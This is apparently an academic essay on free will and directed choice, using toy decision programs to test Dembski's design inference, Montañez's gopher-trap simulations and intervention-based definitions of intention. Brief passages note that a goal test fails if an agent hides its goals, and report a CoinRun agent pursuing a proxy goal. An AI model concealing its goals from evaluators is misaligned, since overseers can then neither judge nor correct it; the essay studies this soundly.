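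Shabo thinks van Inwagen's worry survives this reply. In his example, Clara turns a key, and a device called the Randomizer uses quantum events to light either a red or a white lamp. The red lamp lights. It may have been up to her whether a lamp would light, but it was not up to anyone which one did. He then supposes that scientists have hidden a small randomizer in Clara's head, which sometimes scrambles her deliberation and makes turning the key and not turning it equally likely. When the device fails, she decides for herself, but by coincidence the odds are still even. Shabo grants that Clara, unlike a lamp, acts when she decides. But he asks what makes it up to her which act she performs, if nothing before the decision differs between the cases where she turns the key and those where she doesn't.

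One can look inside a program's replays. Of 1,000 replays of the noisy two-door program with n = 1, about 800 end at the right door and 200 at the left. The right door had more simulated successes in about 640 replays, and unlucky rollouts gave the left door more in about 40. The other 320 or so were ties, which a coin toss split evenly between the doors. So in about 680 replays, the program took a door because it had scored higher. A lopsided coin could produce the same 800 and 200, but none of its results would depend on a score.

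This doesn't give Shabo everything he asks for. Nothing about the program determines how a given rollout goes, or explains why one replay belongs to the 640 and another to the 40. If "up to the agent" means that the agent controls even this, the outcome isn't up to the program. But Dembski's definition requires only that something selected the outcome, as happened in the 680 replays.

Goff, in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, sets a higher standard. He argues that if the laws of physics gave a 90% chance that he will water his dragon tree, they would constrain him no less than if they determined the outcome, because physics can't fix how likely a choice is if that choice is really up to him. No program with stable odds could meet this standard. The third of Pruss's patterns, in which the proportion never settles, isn't enough for freedom, even if a free agent's replays might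 be expected to show it. A broken noise source whose odds drifted lawlessly would show the same pattern, and nobody would think it freer than a working one.

### Where chance enters a decision

Several replies to the luck objection accept that chance plays a part in decisions, but not in the final act. McCall and Lowe, in *Indeterminist Free Will*, say that the way to answer the objection is to locate more precisely where indeterminism occurs in the process of deciding. We can do this for a program by finding the lines of code that draw random numbers.

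Robert Kane, as Müller and Briegel describe his view, limits indeterminism to decisions in which a person is torn between options. He calls these self-forming actions, and he uses the agent's history to explain why the agent is responsible. The closest match in the two-door program is a tie between two equal counts. But a tie involves no conflict between goals, and it doesn't shape later choices, because the program keeps no record of it. The trial-and-error learner comes a little closer, because the result of a random pick changes its record, and the record guides its later picks.

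Two-stage models put chance before the choice. In the version described in Information Philosopher's *Chance*, noise in the brain produces random associations that supply ideas about what to do. A will that is "adequately determined" (quantum effects are too small to disturb it) then selects among these ideas. In this model, chance accounts for the "free" in "free will" and selection accounts for the "will".

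Random search for a delivery route works this way. A two-stage model can therefore explain how a process full of chance produces a selected result. Some luck remains, because people can't select the best idea if it never occurs to them. The model doesn't describe the two-door program, which has the same two doors as options on every run and uses random numbers to help evaluate them rather than to propose them.

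Briegel and Müller say that in a standard planner, which computes the expected payoff of each option and takes the best, randomness is useful only for sampling options when there are too many and for breaking ties. Any other use would sometimes make the planner take a worse option. This happens in the two-door program, which reaches the goal less often than the exact planner. But their standard planner can compute the expected payoffs. When that takes too much computation, a planner can use random rollouts to estimate them, which is a third use for randomness.

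Their own model, projective simulation, is more radical because chance drives the whole process of deciding. The agent's memory is a network of short remembered episodes, or clips. A perception activates one clip, which activates another with a certain probability, and so on until a clip triggers an action. If the action brings a reward, the connections that led to it become stronger.

Their 2018 paper illustrates this with a cat deciding whether to jump onto its owner's sunny desk. It first remembers the warmth of the desk, which makes it jump half the time. Otherwise it remembers getting attention there, which also makes it jump half the time. Otherwise it remembers being brushed off the desk, and then either walks away or goes back to thinking about the warmth. The cat jumps on the first pass with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾ and starts again one time in eight, so the total probability of jumping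 is ¾ ÷ ⅞ = 6/7.

Replays of this cat would show six jumps for every time it walked away, so its choice looks like the roll of a loaded die. Müller and Briegel answer that this describes the decision only from outside. When the cat walks away, it has just remembered being brushed off, and that memory explains what it did even though the memory didn't have to come up. The alternative to jumping at a given moment is usually to go on thinking, not to walk away. The probabilities also reflect the cat's past experience. Müller and Briegel admit that nobody can explain why one memory came up rather than another, but they deny that an action needs that kind of explanation to belong to an agent.

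They contrast this with an agent that first computes the overall probability of each action and then tosses a coin with those odds. They agree that there is "something fishy" about attributing the result of such a toss to the agent. A language model picks each token in roughly this way. But when it writes out a plan, each token affects the probabilities of the next, and the process looks more like the cat's walk through its memories. The coin-tosser and the cat may therefore differ more in scale than in kind, since the same model can resemble either one, depending on whether we consider a single token or a whole plan.

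For Müller and Briegel, a free agent must influence what happens, be able to react in more than one way to the same situation, adapt by learning, and act in ways that make sense for it. The exact planner fails the second condition, and the two-door program fails the third because it learns nothing. Oddly, on their view an agent that has learned to react rigidly can still be free, while one that somebody built to react in the same way is not. That may be reasonable as an account of animals, but it is stricter than Dembski's notion, which requires that something selected the outcome and doesn't mention learning.

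### Whether a reasoner ever needs randomness

People also disagree about whether a good reasoner benefits from chance. The physicist E. T. Jaynes wrote that for every randomized way of doing something, there is a nonrandomized way that gives better results from the same data but takes more thinking. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, quotes this and gives the argument for it. A random mixture of two actions has an expected value between theirs, so it can't beat the better one. The two-door program therefore never does better than the exact planner.

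Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, made a similar argument in 2008. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Worse Than Random*, if adding randomness improves a system, the system must have been doing worse than random before, and anyone who recognizes this should be able to design a better system without randomness. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, he says that when he reads of a randomized improvement, he will check whether the original algorithm was "being somewhere stupid". Simulated annealing partly fits his argument, since its random steps free a search that would otherwise get stuck. Some later versions drop the random test for accepting a worse route.

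Breaking ties is the traditional example on the other side. A donkey halfway between two identical stacks of hay needs some method of picking one or it will starve. Icard points out that any method will do, random or not. The two-door program could always take the left door in a tie. With n = 1, it would then find the goal's side 96% of the time when the goal was on the left and 64% when it was on the right, which still averages 80%.

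Opponents are a better reason to randomize. In a penalty kick, a goalkeeper who can tell which way the ball will go has a large advantage. In Icard's simple version, the only stable pair of strategies is for both players to pick a side at random with equal odds, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Müller and Briegel note that cockroaches flee unpredictably for much the same reason. Suppose an opponent can work out which door the two-door program will take and then moves the goal to the opposite side. A program that always follows its calculation reaches the goal 20% of the time, while one that tosses a coin reaches it 50% of the time wherever the goal is. But if the opponent knows the seed, the coin-tossing program also reaches the goal only 20% of the time.

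Defenders of Jaynes's position reply that a kicker should estimate which way the goalkeeper will dive. If one side is even slightly more likely, kicking to the other is better than tossing a coin. Icard thinks this is correct for someone with time to form a good estimate. A kicker usually lacks that time, and then tossing a coin may be the best option.

Icard's stronger argument concerns memory. An agent watches a series of coin tosses and has to guess whether the coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. It has only enough memory to hold its current guess. Without randomness, its best strategy is to guess 99% until it sees a tail and then guess 90% for ever. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but after 500 it is hardly better than chance, because by then it has almost certainly seen a tail whichever coin it is. If it instead has about a 3% chance of going back to 99% each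 time it sees a head, it is right at least 77% of the time, however long the series. More thinking wouldn't close the gap, since the limit is on memory.

A seeded generator has to store its current state, so an agent with enough memory for only one guess would need an outside source of noise. This advantage of physical noise comes from saving memory and doesn't depend on whether the past determined the noise. Icard also reports that, when time is the limit, most researchers now believe randomness doesn't fundamentally expand the set of problems that computers can solve efficiently.

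Jaynes is therefore close to right about agents with unlimited resources, but wrong if his claim also covers agents with a fixed memory. Randomness is a means of reaching a goal under particular limits, so an agent that doesn't need it is no less directed.

### Whether agency is only a failure to predict

Another proposal, from the LessWrong post *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, is that what people call agency is often their own inability to explain and predict what something does, rather than any feature of the thing itself. People shout at a computer that misbehaves, while the programmer who wrote the code sees a bug. Video game characters seem less like agents when a player can predict them better. A tornado that someone keeps failing to escape can seem to be chasing them.

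The post attributes the impression of agency to having no useful prediction at all, not to randomness itself. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can still usefully predict that half the tosses will be heads.

This is more plausible as psychology than as an account of what agency is. It may explain why people once saw gods in the weather. But one commenter, who had written a simulated robot that hunts for virtual food, was willing to call it a limited agent while knowing exactly how it worked. Another said that a player whose moves are predictable may seem stupid but still makes moves. The post's author replied that agency is relative to the observer, and that a superintelligence would regard people as mere processors.

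The two-door program with five rollouts shows the difficulty. An observer who knows the code, the seed and the goal's location can predict every door the program chooses. A second observer, who knows only where the goal is and that the program heads for it, will be right 98% of the time. A third, who knows none of this, will be right half the time if the goal moves at random. Under the proposal, the same run would show agency to the third observer and none to the first. If all three had the code, they could still agree about whether the door depended on the goal.

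Predictability can even count in favour of direction. Suppose one observer has noticed that the program nearly always goes to the room on the right, and another knows that it heads for the goal. Both predict equally well until somebody moves the goal to the room on the left. The first observer then gets nearly every prediction wrong, while the second still predicts correctly 98% of the time.

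## Judging direction from the results alone

An observer who can't read a program's code can still record which doors it takes. Dembski developed his method of detecting design for observers in roughly this position. *Specification* (Dembski, 2005) restricts the method to circumstantial evidence, such as an odd piece of rock that may or may not be an arrowhead. A father who watches his daughter draw a picture doesn't need the method. If it works on programs, a list of the doors a program took should be enough to tell directed contingency from blind contingency.

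### The explanatory filter

In *The Design Inference*, Dembski calls his procedure the explanatory filter. One uses it to attribute an event to regularity (his term there for necessity), chance or design. Elsberry, in a review that is also titled *The Design Inference*, sets out the steps:

1. If the event had a high probability, attribute it to regularity.
2. If it had an intermediate probability, attribute it to chance.
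3. If it had a low probability and matches a specification, attribute it to design. If it had a low probability but matches no specification, attribute it to chance.

Design is whatever remains at the end, so the observer never has to say what a designer would have done.

The third step needs a figure for "low", which depends on how many opportunities the event had to occur. In *Specification*, Dembski imagines a prisoner who goes free once he tosses 23 heads in a row. The chance that any particular 23 tosses all land heads is about 1 in 8 million. But if he tosses a coin every five seconds of his working day, he makes about 18 million tosses in ten years, so he can expect to get out in roughly that time. If he needed 100 heads in a row, he could not expect to get out in his lifetime.

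Dembski wanted a figure that allows for every possible opportunity. He multiplied generous estimates of the number of particles in the universe (10⁸⁰), the number of times a particle can change in a second (10⁴⁵) and the duration of the universe in seconds (10²⁵). The product, 10¹⁵⁰, is his upper limit on how many events anyone could specify. He rejects chance if a specified event had a probability below half of 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Fitelson and colleagues call this a fallacy, because a limit on how many events creatures can describe puts no limit on how improbable real events are. They are right, but it matters little when the only rival explanation is a fair coin, since anyone would reject that explanation long before the probability fell that low.

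The 2005 paper replaces the fixed bound with a formula that also takes into account how simple the pattern is. Dembski explains the idea with poker hands. "Royal flush" and "single pair" are equally short descriptions, but a pack of cards allows only 4 royal flushes and 1,098,240 single pairs, so only the royal flush is suspicious. "Four aces and the king of diamonds" fits just one hand, which makes it less probable still. But one could describe any other hand in about as many words, so it is less suspicious than the royal flush. The formula for specified complexity combines the two considerations:

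χ = −log₂[10¹²⁰ × φ(T) × P(T|H)]

Here P(T|H) is the probability of the pattern T if the chance hypothesis H is true, and φ(T) is the number of patterns the observer could describe at least as simply as T. The factor 10¹²⁰ is Seth Lloyd's estimate of the maximum number of bit operations the observable universe could have performed. Dembski rejects H when χ is greater than 1, meaning the product in brackets is below ½. He keeps 10⁻¹⁵⁰ as a rule of thumb because he thinks φ will seldom exceed 10³⁰.

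The first edition of *The Design Inference* required a low probability and, separately, a pattern that the observer could construct from knowledge independent of the event. In *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, Dembski now defines a specification as a pattern with a short description, and he combines the two requirements in a single measure by subtracting the bits in the description from the bits of improbability. The second edition of the book (2023), written with Winston Ewert, also explains specification by the length of a description. It compares Darth Vader telling Luke Skywalker that he is his father with a parody in which the villain is the hero's "father's brother's nephew's cousin's former roommate", a relationship so long-winded that it could connect almost any two people. Using short descriptions changes how an observer recognises a specification, but the observer still infers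 design by ruling out chance.

### Five hundred right doors

Suppose the exact planner makes 500 attempts with the goal always in the right-hand room, and it takes the right-hand door every time. An observer who knows nothing about the code supposes that the program tosses a fair coin. On that hypothesis, the run has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, and 500 is the shortest run whose probability falls below Dembski's original bound. The pattern is also easy to describe, so the observer rejects chance and infers design.

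The later formula leads to the same conclusion. Dembski says only one other sequence, all zeros, is as simple to describe as a sequence of all ones, so φ is 2. The specified complexity is then 500 − 398.6 − 1, or about 100, and a run of 401 ones would have been enough. The newest measure would give 480 if the description took 20 bits.

The same calculation gives some odd results for the other programs. The figures below are this report's own. For the two-door programs, they assume that each program takes the right door the expected number of times, and they allow for 1,000 patterns as simple as "at least 490 right doors".

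| Program | Doors taken in 500 attempts | Probability of at least this many under a fair coin | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 500 right | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ | 100 |
| Left-door program | 500 left | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ | 100 |
| Two-door program, n = 5 | 490 right | 8 × 10⁻¹³¹ | 24 |
| Two-door program, n = 1 | 400 right | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | −265 |

The left-door program has no goal or model and walks away from the goal every time, yet it scores exactly as high as the exact planner. The two-door program with one rollout per door compares its options, but its score is far too low to infer design. Nobody would believe that it was tossing a fair coin, since a coin would produce 400 right doors in only about one of every 10⁴³ sets of 500 attempts. Watching about 1,800 attempts instead of 500 would bring the probability below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. The verdict therefore depends on how long someone watches, although the program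 makes each choice in the same way throughout.

Even for the exact planner, the filter classifies the whole run of right doors as design but each single right door as chance, because each had a probability of ½ under the coin hypothesis. Fitelson and colleagues point out that this happens with any event that is a conjunction of smaller ones. It is especially a problem here because directed contingency is supposed to be a feature of each choice.

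Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski’s “complex specified information”*, suggest that if specified complexity detects anything, it detects the output of simple computations. This fits the table well, because a short program can print any sequence that has a short description, and "go left" is a very short program. So when a pattern's short description makes us doubt that coin tosses produced it, the same description makes a simple mechanism a more plausible source.

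### Admitting the program as a hypothesis

So far the observer has considered only a fair coin. If the observer also considers the exact planner, the probability of 500 right doors under that hypothesis is 1, and χ falls from 100 to about −400. The filter then stops at its first step and the verdict is necessity, even though the doors and the program are the same.

The filter gives a verdict of design if the observer leaves out the program that actually produced the result, but it can't do so if the observer includes the program. It then attributes the exact planner's run to necessity and the noisy two-door program's 400 right doors to chance, since that program's code makes a number close to 400 likely. The problem is general. The better a process selects, the more probable its result is given that process, so once an observer understands how the process works, its success counts against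 a verdict of design.

People are no easier than programs to judge from results alone. Elsberry and Shallit list hypotheses that Dembski never considered for Caputo, the official who put his own party first on the ballot in 40 of 41 elections. A mobster may have forced him at gunpoint and been out of town once, or he may have unknowingly used a two-headed coin from his son's magic set. Their most serious suggestion is that evolution and experience shaped Caputo's brain, a neural network "with its limited look-ahead capabilities", and that it settled on favouring Democrats because this protected his standing in the party. This explanation still describes cheating, but in terms of its causes. If someone could calculate the probabilities and the record turned out to be likely, Dembski's filter would attribute the cheating to necessity or chance.

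Dembski's 1998 stipulation that regularity, chance and design exclude one another is part of the difficulty. Fitelson and colleagues object that it leaves no room for mixed explanations. The two-door program needs one, since fixed rules set its steps, random numbers supply its rollouts, and it takes a door because that door scored higher. The 2005 formula already blurs the line between regularity and chance, because H can include material mechanisms as well as pure luck. The Discovery Institute, the movement's leading organisation, also allows that a structure may come from a combination of chance, law and design. If the categories can overlap, finding regularity or chance would no longer rule out design, though ruling out both would still leave it. An observer who stopped at the first category that fitted would therefore miss design in programs that combine all three.

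Critics say that Dembski may have overlooked a hypothesis. He replies that the mere possibility of an unknown chance process is no reason to doubt a conclusion, and that scientists reason by elimination all the time, though he grants that they may turn out to be wrong. This is reasonable up to a point, but the history of pulsars shows the risk. In 1967 the astronomer Jocelyn Bell recorded radio pulses 1.337 seconds apart, and her team once tracked the signal for half an hour, or about 1,340 pulses. Like 500 right doors, the sequence was extremely improbable as random noise and very easy to describe. The team half-jokingly named the source LGM-1, for "little green men". They abandoned the idea that it was intelligent after finding similar signals from other directions, and the accepted explanation is now spinning neutron stars. Elsberry and Shallit tell this story to show that the astronomers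 weighed intelligent and natural explanations side by side. Elsberry's own alternative to the filter has a final category, "unknown cause", which would have suited the signal in 1967.

The exact planner isn't an unknown hypothesis. Dembski's best reply is that the program does not compete with design, because somebody designed it. Someone who finds a printed letter doesn't abandon the idea of an author on discovering that a printer made the marks. As Dembski said in 1997, the output is necessary given the program. He would add that the choice lies further back, with the programmer. Whether programmers supply the result depends on whose goal the program pursues. But even if the reply is correct, it makes "design" a judgment about the history of the doors. An observer could be right that a person was involved somewhere and still not know whether the program selected anything, because somebody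 also wrote the left-door program.

### Comparing explanations instead of eliminating them

Fitelson and colleagues would compare hypotheses rather than eliminate them, favouring whichever makes the evidence more probable. In their example, either 10% or 1% of the balls in an urn are green, and seven of ten balls drawn are green. Both hypotheses make this very unlikely, so a rule that rejects any hypothesis whose predictions fail would reject both, although one must be true. A comparison favours the 10% hypothesis by a factor of about 7.5 million.

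Dembski replies that comparison tacitly relies on specification. Caputo's exact sequence had about one chance in 2 trillion under a fair draw, but so did every other sequence. Dembski says Caputo is incriminated by the much larger event of at least 40 Democrats in 41 elections, which had a chance of about one in 50 billion. Picking out that event requires a specification, and he considers a comparison based on the exact sequence irrelevant.

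A simple calculation contradicts this. Suppose that, before looking at the record, we guess that a cheat would put his own party first nine times in ten. The exact sequence of 40 Democrats and one Republican then has a probability of 0.9⁴⁰ × 0.1, or about 0.0015. That is some 3 billion times its probability under a fair draw, and we didn't have to group it with any other sequence to calculate this. We did have to assume what a cheat would do, which the filter was meant to make unnecessary.

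Dembski thinks nobody should have to say this. Archaeologists recognise tools without knowing what they were for. He asks how anyone recognised earlier arrowheads as designed if people can recognise one only from experience of designed arrowheads. Even someone who watched people chipping at stones would have to judge whether they did it deliberately. This is a fair challenge in archaeology, but it has less force for software, where someone can end the chain of inferences by reading the code.

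Comparison does better than the filter, but it cannot always distinguish a program that has a goal from one that doesn't. The exact planner is certain to take the right-hand door all 500 times, and so is a program that always takes that door and has no goal. Both make this result 2⁵⁰⁰ times as probable as a fair coin does, and further attempts would not favour one program over the other as long as the goal stays in the right-hand room.

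### Natural selection

In a 1998 newsgroup post, Elsberry applied the three marks of agency to natural selection, which selects without anybody's help. Heritable variations arise (actualization), some leave fewer descendants and dwindle (exclusion), and the environment determines which ones do well (specification). He concluded that either Dembski had shown that natural selection is intelligent, or no test could distinguish it from an intelligent agent.

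Specification is the most doubtful of the three, because a pattern defined afterwards as "whatever survived" would fit any survivors. But one can often state the pattern in advance. A biologist who knows that snow covers a hillside for half the year can predict, before any white hares are born, that they will do better there than brown ones.

In his review, Elsberry argues against dismissing natural selection as a mixture of regularity and chance, because the filter sorts events, not causes. Dembski accepts that intelligent agents can produce events of all three classes, and the same may be true of natural selection. One therefore has to examine the results of natural selection to determine which class they belong to.

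In his 2005 paper, Dembski requires the chance hypothesis for a biological structure to take Darwinian mechanisms into account. If natural selection made a structure probable enough, anyone using the method would attribute it to natural selection rather than design. This protects the method from Elsberry's conclusion only when someone can work out the probability. Dembski concedes that nobody has yet done the precise calculation for his favourite example, the bacterial flagellum, which is a rotating tail. As with the exact planner, the selecting process is not counted as design because it succeeds too reliably.

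Elsberry's objection is stronger as a point about the definition of choice. If directed contingency means only that something selected the outcome, white hares on a snowy hillside qualify, although nothing predicted that they would do well. Dembski could exclude them by requiring purpose or foresight, but the three marks don't include either. A specification may show that an outcome was selected without showing what kind of thing selected it.

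### A statistical test on gopher traps

Researchers have tried out a test of this sort on artifacts whose origin they knew. Hom, Maina-Kilaas and colleagues, in *The Gopher’s Gambit*, simulated gophers that have to decide whether to enter a box with food in it. The box may be a trap that somebody designed to kill them, or a random arrangement of wires and lasers, which kills a gopher only 1.9% of the time. Some gophers could apply a statistical test, based on a 2018 paper by one of the team, George Montañez, about complex specified information. The test measures coherence, which is the number of properly matched connections per wire or laser. It then computes

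S(x) = −log₂[|X| (1 + ln |X|) × p(x) × F(x)]

where |X| is the number of possible traps, p(x) is the probability of trap x on the chance hypothesis, and F(x) is the share of all traps that are at least as coherent as x. A gopher treats the trap as designed if S is at least 13.29 bits, which limits false alarms to one in 10,000.

The team assumed every arrangement was equally likely, so p(x) is 1/|X| and cancels the first factor. With 4.28 × 10¹⁷ possible traps, 1 + ln |X| is about 41.6. A trap therefore counts as designed only if it is among the most coherent 2.4 in a million. Only 17 of 20 million random traps met this threshold, while all 63 human-designed traps did. The designers were aiming for traps that killed reliably, not for coherence.

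The test helped the gophers survive. When one box in five was a designed trap, just over 11% of the gophers with the test survived fifty boxes, compared with 0.4% of those without it. Caution alone didn't explain the difference, because gophers that avoided boxes just as often, but at random, died sooner.

*The Gopher Grounds* then applied the test to the evolved traps, 100 for each fitness function.

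| What the fitness function rewarded | Evolved traps that counted as designed |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 100% |
| Coherence and deadliness together | 77% |
| Deadliness | 0% |
| Resemblance to a random target trap | 0% |
| Nothing (random scores) | 0% |

None of the traps that the algorithm selected only for deadliness counted as designed, because the test measures coherence and these traps didn't need it. A trap that fails the test may therefore still have been selected. A positive result is better evidence that something favoured coherence, but it doesn't show whether that was a person or an algorithm. The team left open whether a higher threshold could separate traps that people designed directly from those that evolved.

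Scoring a trap for deadliness involves a prediction about gophers, while scoring it for coherence only involves counting connections. Yet the test classified as designed every trap that the algorithm selected for coherence alone, and none that it selected for deadliness alone. The test is a reasonably good test of coherence, but a trap's coherence does not show whether foresight was involved in producing it.

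The team also tried a more realistic chance hypothesis. Instead of assuming that all traps were equally likely, they estimated the probabilities from the traps the algorithm had actually produced, and they tested gophers on traps evolved for both coherence and deadliness. The better estimate gave the gophers virtually no advantage, or even a slight disadvantage. Fewer starved but more died by laser, which suggests that they entered traps more readily. Similarly, the exact planner's run of right doors stopped being surprising once the observer considered the program that produced it. A later paper, *Generating the Gopher's Grounds*, also found no strong survival advantage for gophers that used the test when a genetic algorithm produced the traps.

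### A planner and a learner with identical results

For some pairs of programs, no test of the results, whether of coherence or any other property, can show which one plans ahead. The two-door program with three rollouts per door takes the right door 94.2% of the time. The trial-and-error learner has no model and never simulates anything, but once it has enough experience to rank the doors, it takes the right one with probability 1 − ε/2. Setting ε to about 0.116 gives it the same 94.2%.

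Each program then chooses independently of its earlier choices, so both programs are equally likely to produce any given sequence of doors. An observer who arrived after the learner had gained its experience could watch a million attempts and find strong evidence that something favours the right door, but no evidence about whether the program simulates its options or relies on its record of past attempts.

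## Judging direction by changing the goal or the world

The planner and the learner, whose results were indistinguishable, behave differently once the goal moves. Suppose each has made 1,000 attempts with the goal in the right-hand room. Someone then moves the goal to the left-hand room and enters the new location in the planner. From the next attempt on, the planner takes the left-hand door 94.2% of the time. The learner stores no location to update, so it continues to favour the right-hand door until the left-hand door has the better record. This takes about another 1,000 attempts, because the record averages old attempts with new ones.

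Someone who can interfere with a program therefore has evidence that someone who only watches it lacks. Philosophers and computer scientists have based several definitions of goals, intentions and agency on such interventions, real or imagined.

### Blocking the best action

The Intentional Agency Experiment is a thought experiment that tests whether an agent has a particular goal. The tester works out which available action would make the goal most likely and sees whether the agent takes it. If it doesn't, the agent doesn't have the goal and the test ends. If it does, the tester tells it that this action is certain to fail and lets it change its mind. An agent with the goal should then take the next best action. The tester tells it that this one will fail too, and so on. The result is a position on a scale, because each round the agent passes counts as evidence of a higher degree of agency.

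The tester can run this on the two-door program with five rollouts per door by setting the right door's chance of success to zero in the program's model. The program passes the first round, before the change, with probability 0.980. In the second round, no rollout through the right door succeeds, so the program takes the left door if at least one of that door's five rollouts does, which has probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672. Otherwise neither door has any successes, and the coin flip selects the left door half the time. The program therefore takes the left door in the second round with probability 0.672 + 0.164 = 0.836.

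| Program | Passes round one | Passes round two, if it reaches it | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin only (n = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two-door program, n = 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Two-door program, n = 3 | 0.942 | 0.744 | 0.70 |
| Two-door program, n = 5 | 0.980 | 0.836 | 0.82 |
| Exact planner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Program that always takes the right door | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second round is useful because, as the last row shows, a program that always goes right looks perfect until someone blocks the right-hand door.

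The test as described would still misjudge the two-door program fairly often. The five-rollout version fails in 18% of runs even though it always compares its options, and the coin passes in 25% of runs without comparing anything. Repeating the test and comparing pass frequencies reduces these errors. In 20 repetitions, the program should pass both rounds about 16 times and the coin about 5 times. With a pass mark of 12, the program would fail about once in 200 such series, and the coin would pass about once in 1,000.

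One can also loosen the rule that a single wrong action ends the test, for example by accepting nearly optimal actions or by giving the agent more time to plan. With more time, the two-door program can run more rollouts, and its chance of passing both rounds approaches 1 as the number of rollouts grows.

A common objection is that a rock in a bowl also seems directed, because it rolls to the bottom wherever one places it, as if it wanted to be there. The test records only what a thing does, not whether it could have done anything else. In practice, we learn that the rock had no other action available by seeing that it has nothing to move itself with, rather than by testing it.

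One reply is that an "action" in this test is an answer to a hypothetical question, which nobody can put to a rock. Strictly speaking, nobody can put one to an ant either. If a tester places an obstacle between an ant and some sugar and the ant climbs over it, the tester has only failed to convey that the route was hopeless. The reply therefore excludes the rock, but it also limits the test to things that can take in hypothetical information. Planning programs are among the few things that clearly can, because a tester can change what the program's model predicts for a door without touching the door.

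A harder objection to answer is that a wrong action shows that an agent lacks a goal only if we already know how the agent gets from its goals to its actions. Suppose a program takes the right-hand door 98% of the time while the goal is behind it. The program may have the goal of reaching that room and be good at choosing doors. It may instead have the goal of staying out of that room and be so bad at choosing doors that it nearly always picks the wrong one. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in both rounds.

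Defenders of the test can say that it defines having a goal within an idealised model, much as a physicist might define free fall without air resistance, and that applying any such model to real things takes further assumptions. That is fair, but someone still has to justify those assumptions in each case. We can do this for the two-door program by reading its code, which takes the door with more successes, but nobody can point to the corresponding line in a large neural network. The test also fails if the agent knows about it and has reason to hide its goals.

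### Guaranteeing the outcome

Instead of making an action fail, a tester can guarantee the outcome whatever the agent does. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, base a definition of intention on this. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided it were guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Suppose Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends to make them grow.

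The definition separates intended outcomes from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, Bob would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. If he were going to get the insurance money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to collect it.

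In the formal version, the agent follows a policy π, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and could have followed another policy π′. Its utility U measures how good the result is for it. The central condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as under π in the settings W]

where E is the expected value, Y is a set of outcomes, and a setting is one way in which all the chance events could turn out. The right-hand side gives the value of the alternative if, in the settings W, the outcomes Y came out as they would have under π. A further condition requires Y and W to be minimal: nobody could remove any outcome or setting and still satisfy the inequality. This prevents side effects from slipping in among the intended outcomes.

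The exact planner is the easiest case. Suppose each attempt has an 80% chance that both doors lead to their own sides and a 20% chance that both lead to the opposite sides. With the goal on the right, the right door is worth 0.8 and the left door 0.2. Now suppose the left door is guaranteed to succeed whenever the right door would have. The left door then succeeds in those 80% of attempts because of the guarantee, and in the other 20% because it leads to the opposite side. It is now worth 1, more than the right door's 0.8, so the condition holds. Without the guarantee the left door is worth only 0.2, so the guarantee was necessary, and the planner therefore intends to reach the goal.

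If the right door also squeaks, guaranteeing that the left door will squeak too leaves the left door's value at 0.2, so the planner causes the squeak without intending it. If the right door happens to lead to the wrong room, the planner doesn't intend that either. Ward and colleagues discuss a robot surgeon that operates because surgery is the patient's only chance. When the patient dies, the operation may have caused the death, but the robot still intended to save the patient.

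All this depends on what the agent believes. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused his uncle's death, but didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. Conversely, if somebody entered the door percentages in the exact planner the wrong way round, it would take the left door and usually miss the goal, but on this definition it would still intend to reach the goal.

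There is also a behavioural version for observers who don't know what the agent believes or wants. They fix the outcome and see whether the agent's policy changes. As an informal example, suppose someone sets both doors in the two-door program to lead to the goal with certainty. All five rollouts through each door then succeed, every comparison is a tie, and the program's preference for the right door falls from 98% to 50%. This is strong evidence that it was taking the right door because that door led to the goal more often.

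This informal test could miss the exact planner's intention. Both doors are now worth 1 to the planner, so it needs a fixed rule for ties. If the rule is "take the right door", its behaviour doesn't change, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the goal never affected its choice. The two-door program breaks ties at random, so its behaviour shows that it is now indifferent between the doors. Ward and colleagues prove that their two formal definitions agree if the agent always does the best thing after any intervention and changes its policy only for a strictly better one. The agreement is only approximate for the two-door program because it sometimes picks the worse door.

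Ward and colleagues built their definition on an earlier one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. As they describe it, the earlier definition counts an agent as intending an outcome if the agent intends to influence the relevant variable and the outcome is the best one possible under its policy. They object that the agent may be unable to affect the best possible outcome. For example, a video app's recommendation program earns utility when a user watches, and it might earn the most if the user fell asleep with the app running, which it can't bring about. Under the earlier definition, the program intends the user to fall asleep but doesn't intend the ordinary viewing that its recommendations produce. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the opposite result, because an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. This is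 an improvement for a program whose success depends partly on random numbers, because the program isn't credited with intending what happens by luck.

### Trying this on trained systems

The behavioural test is more useful for trained systems than for the two-door program, because nobody can read their goals in the code. Ward and colleagues apply it to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player tries to collect a coin. One program was trained with the coin always at the far right of the level. It learned to get there reliably, so it seemed to be after the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not enough of a reason for it to go there. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did change its route, so by this test it intended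 to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who suspected a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they told it to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead.

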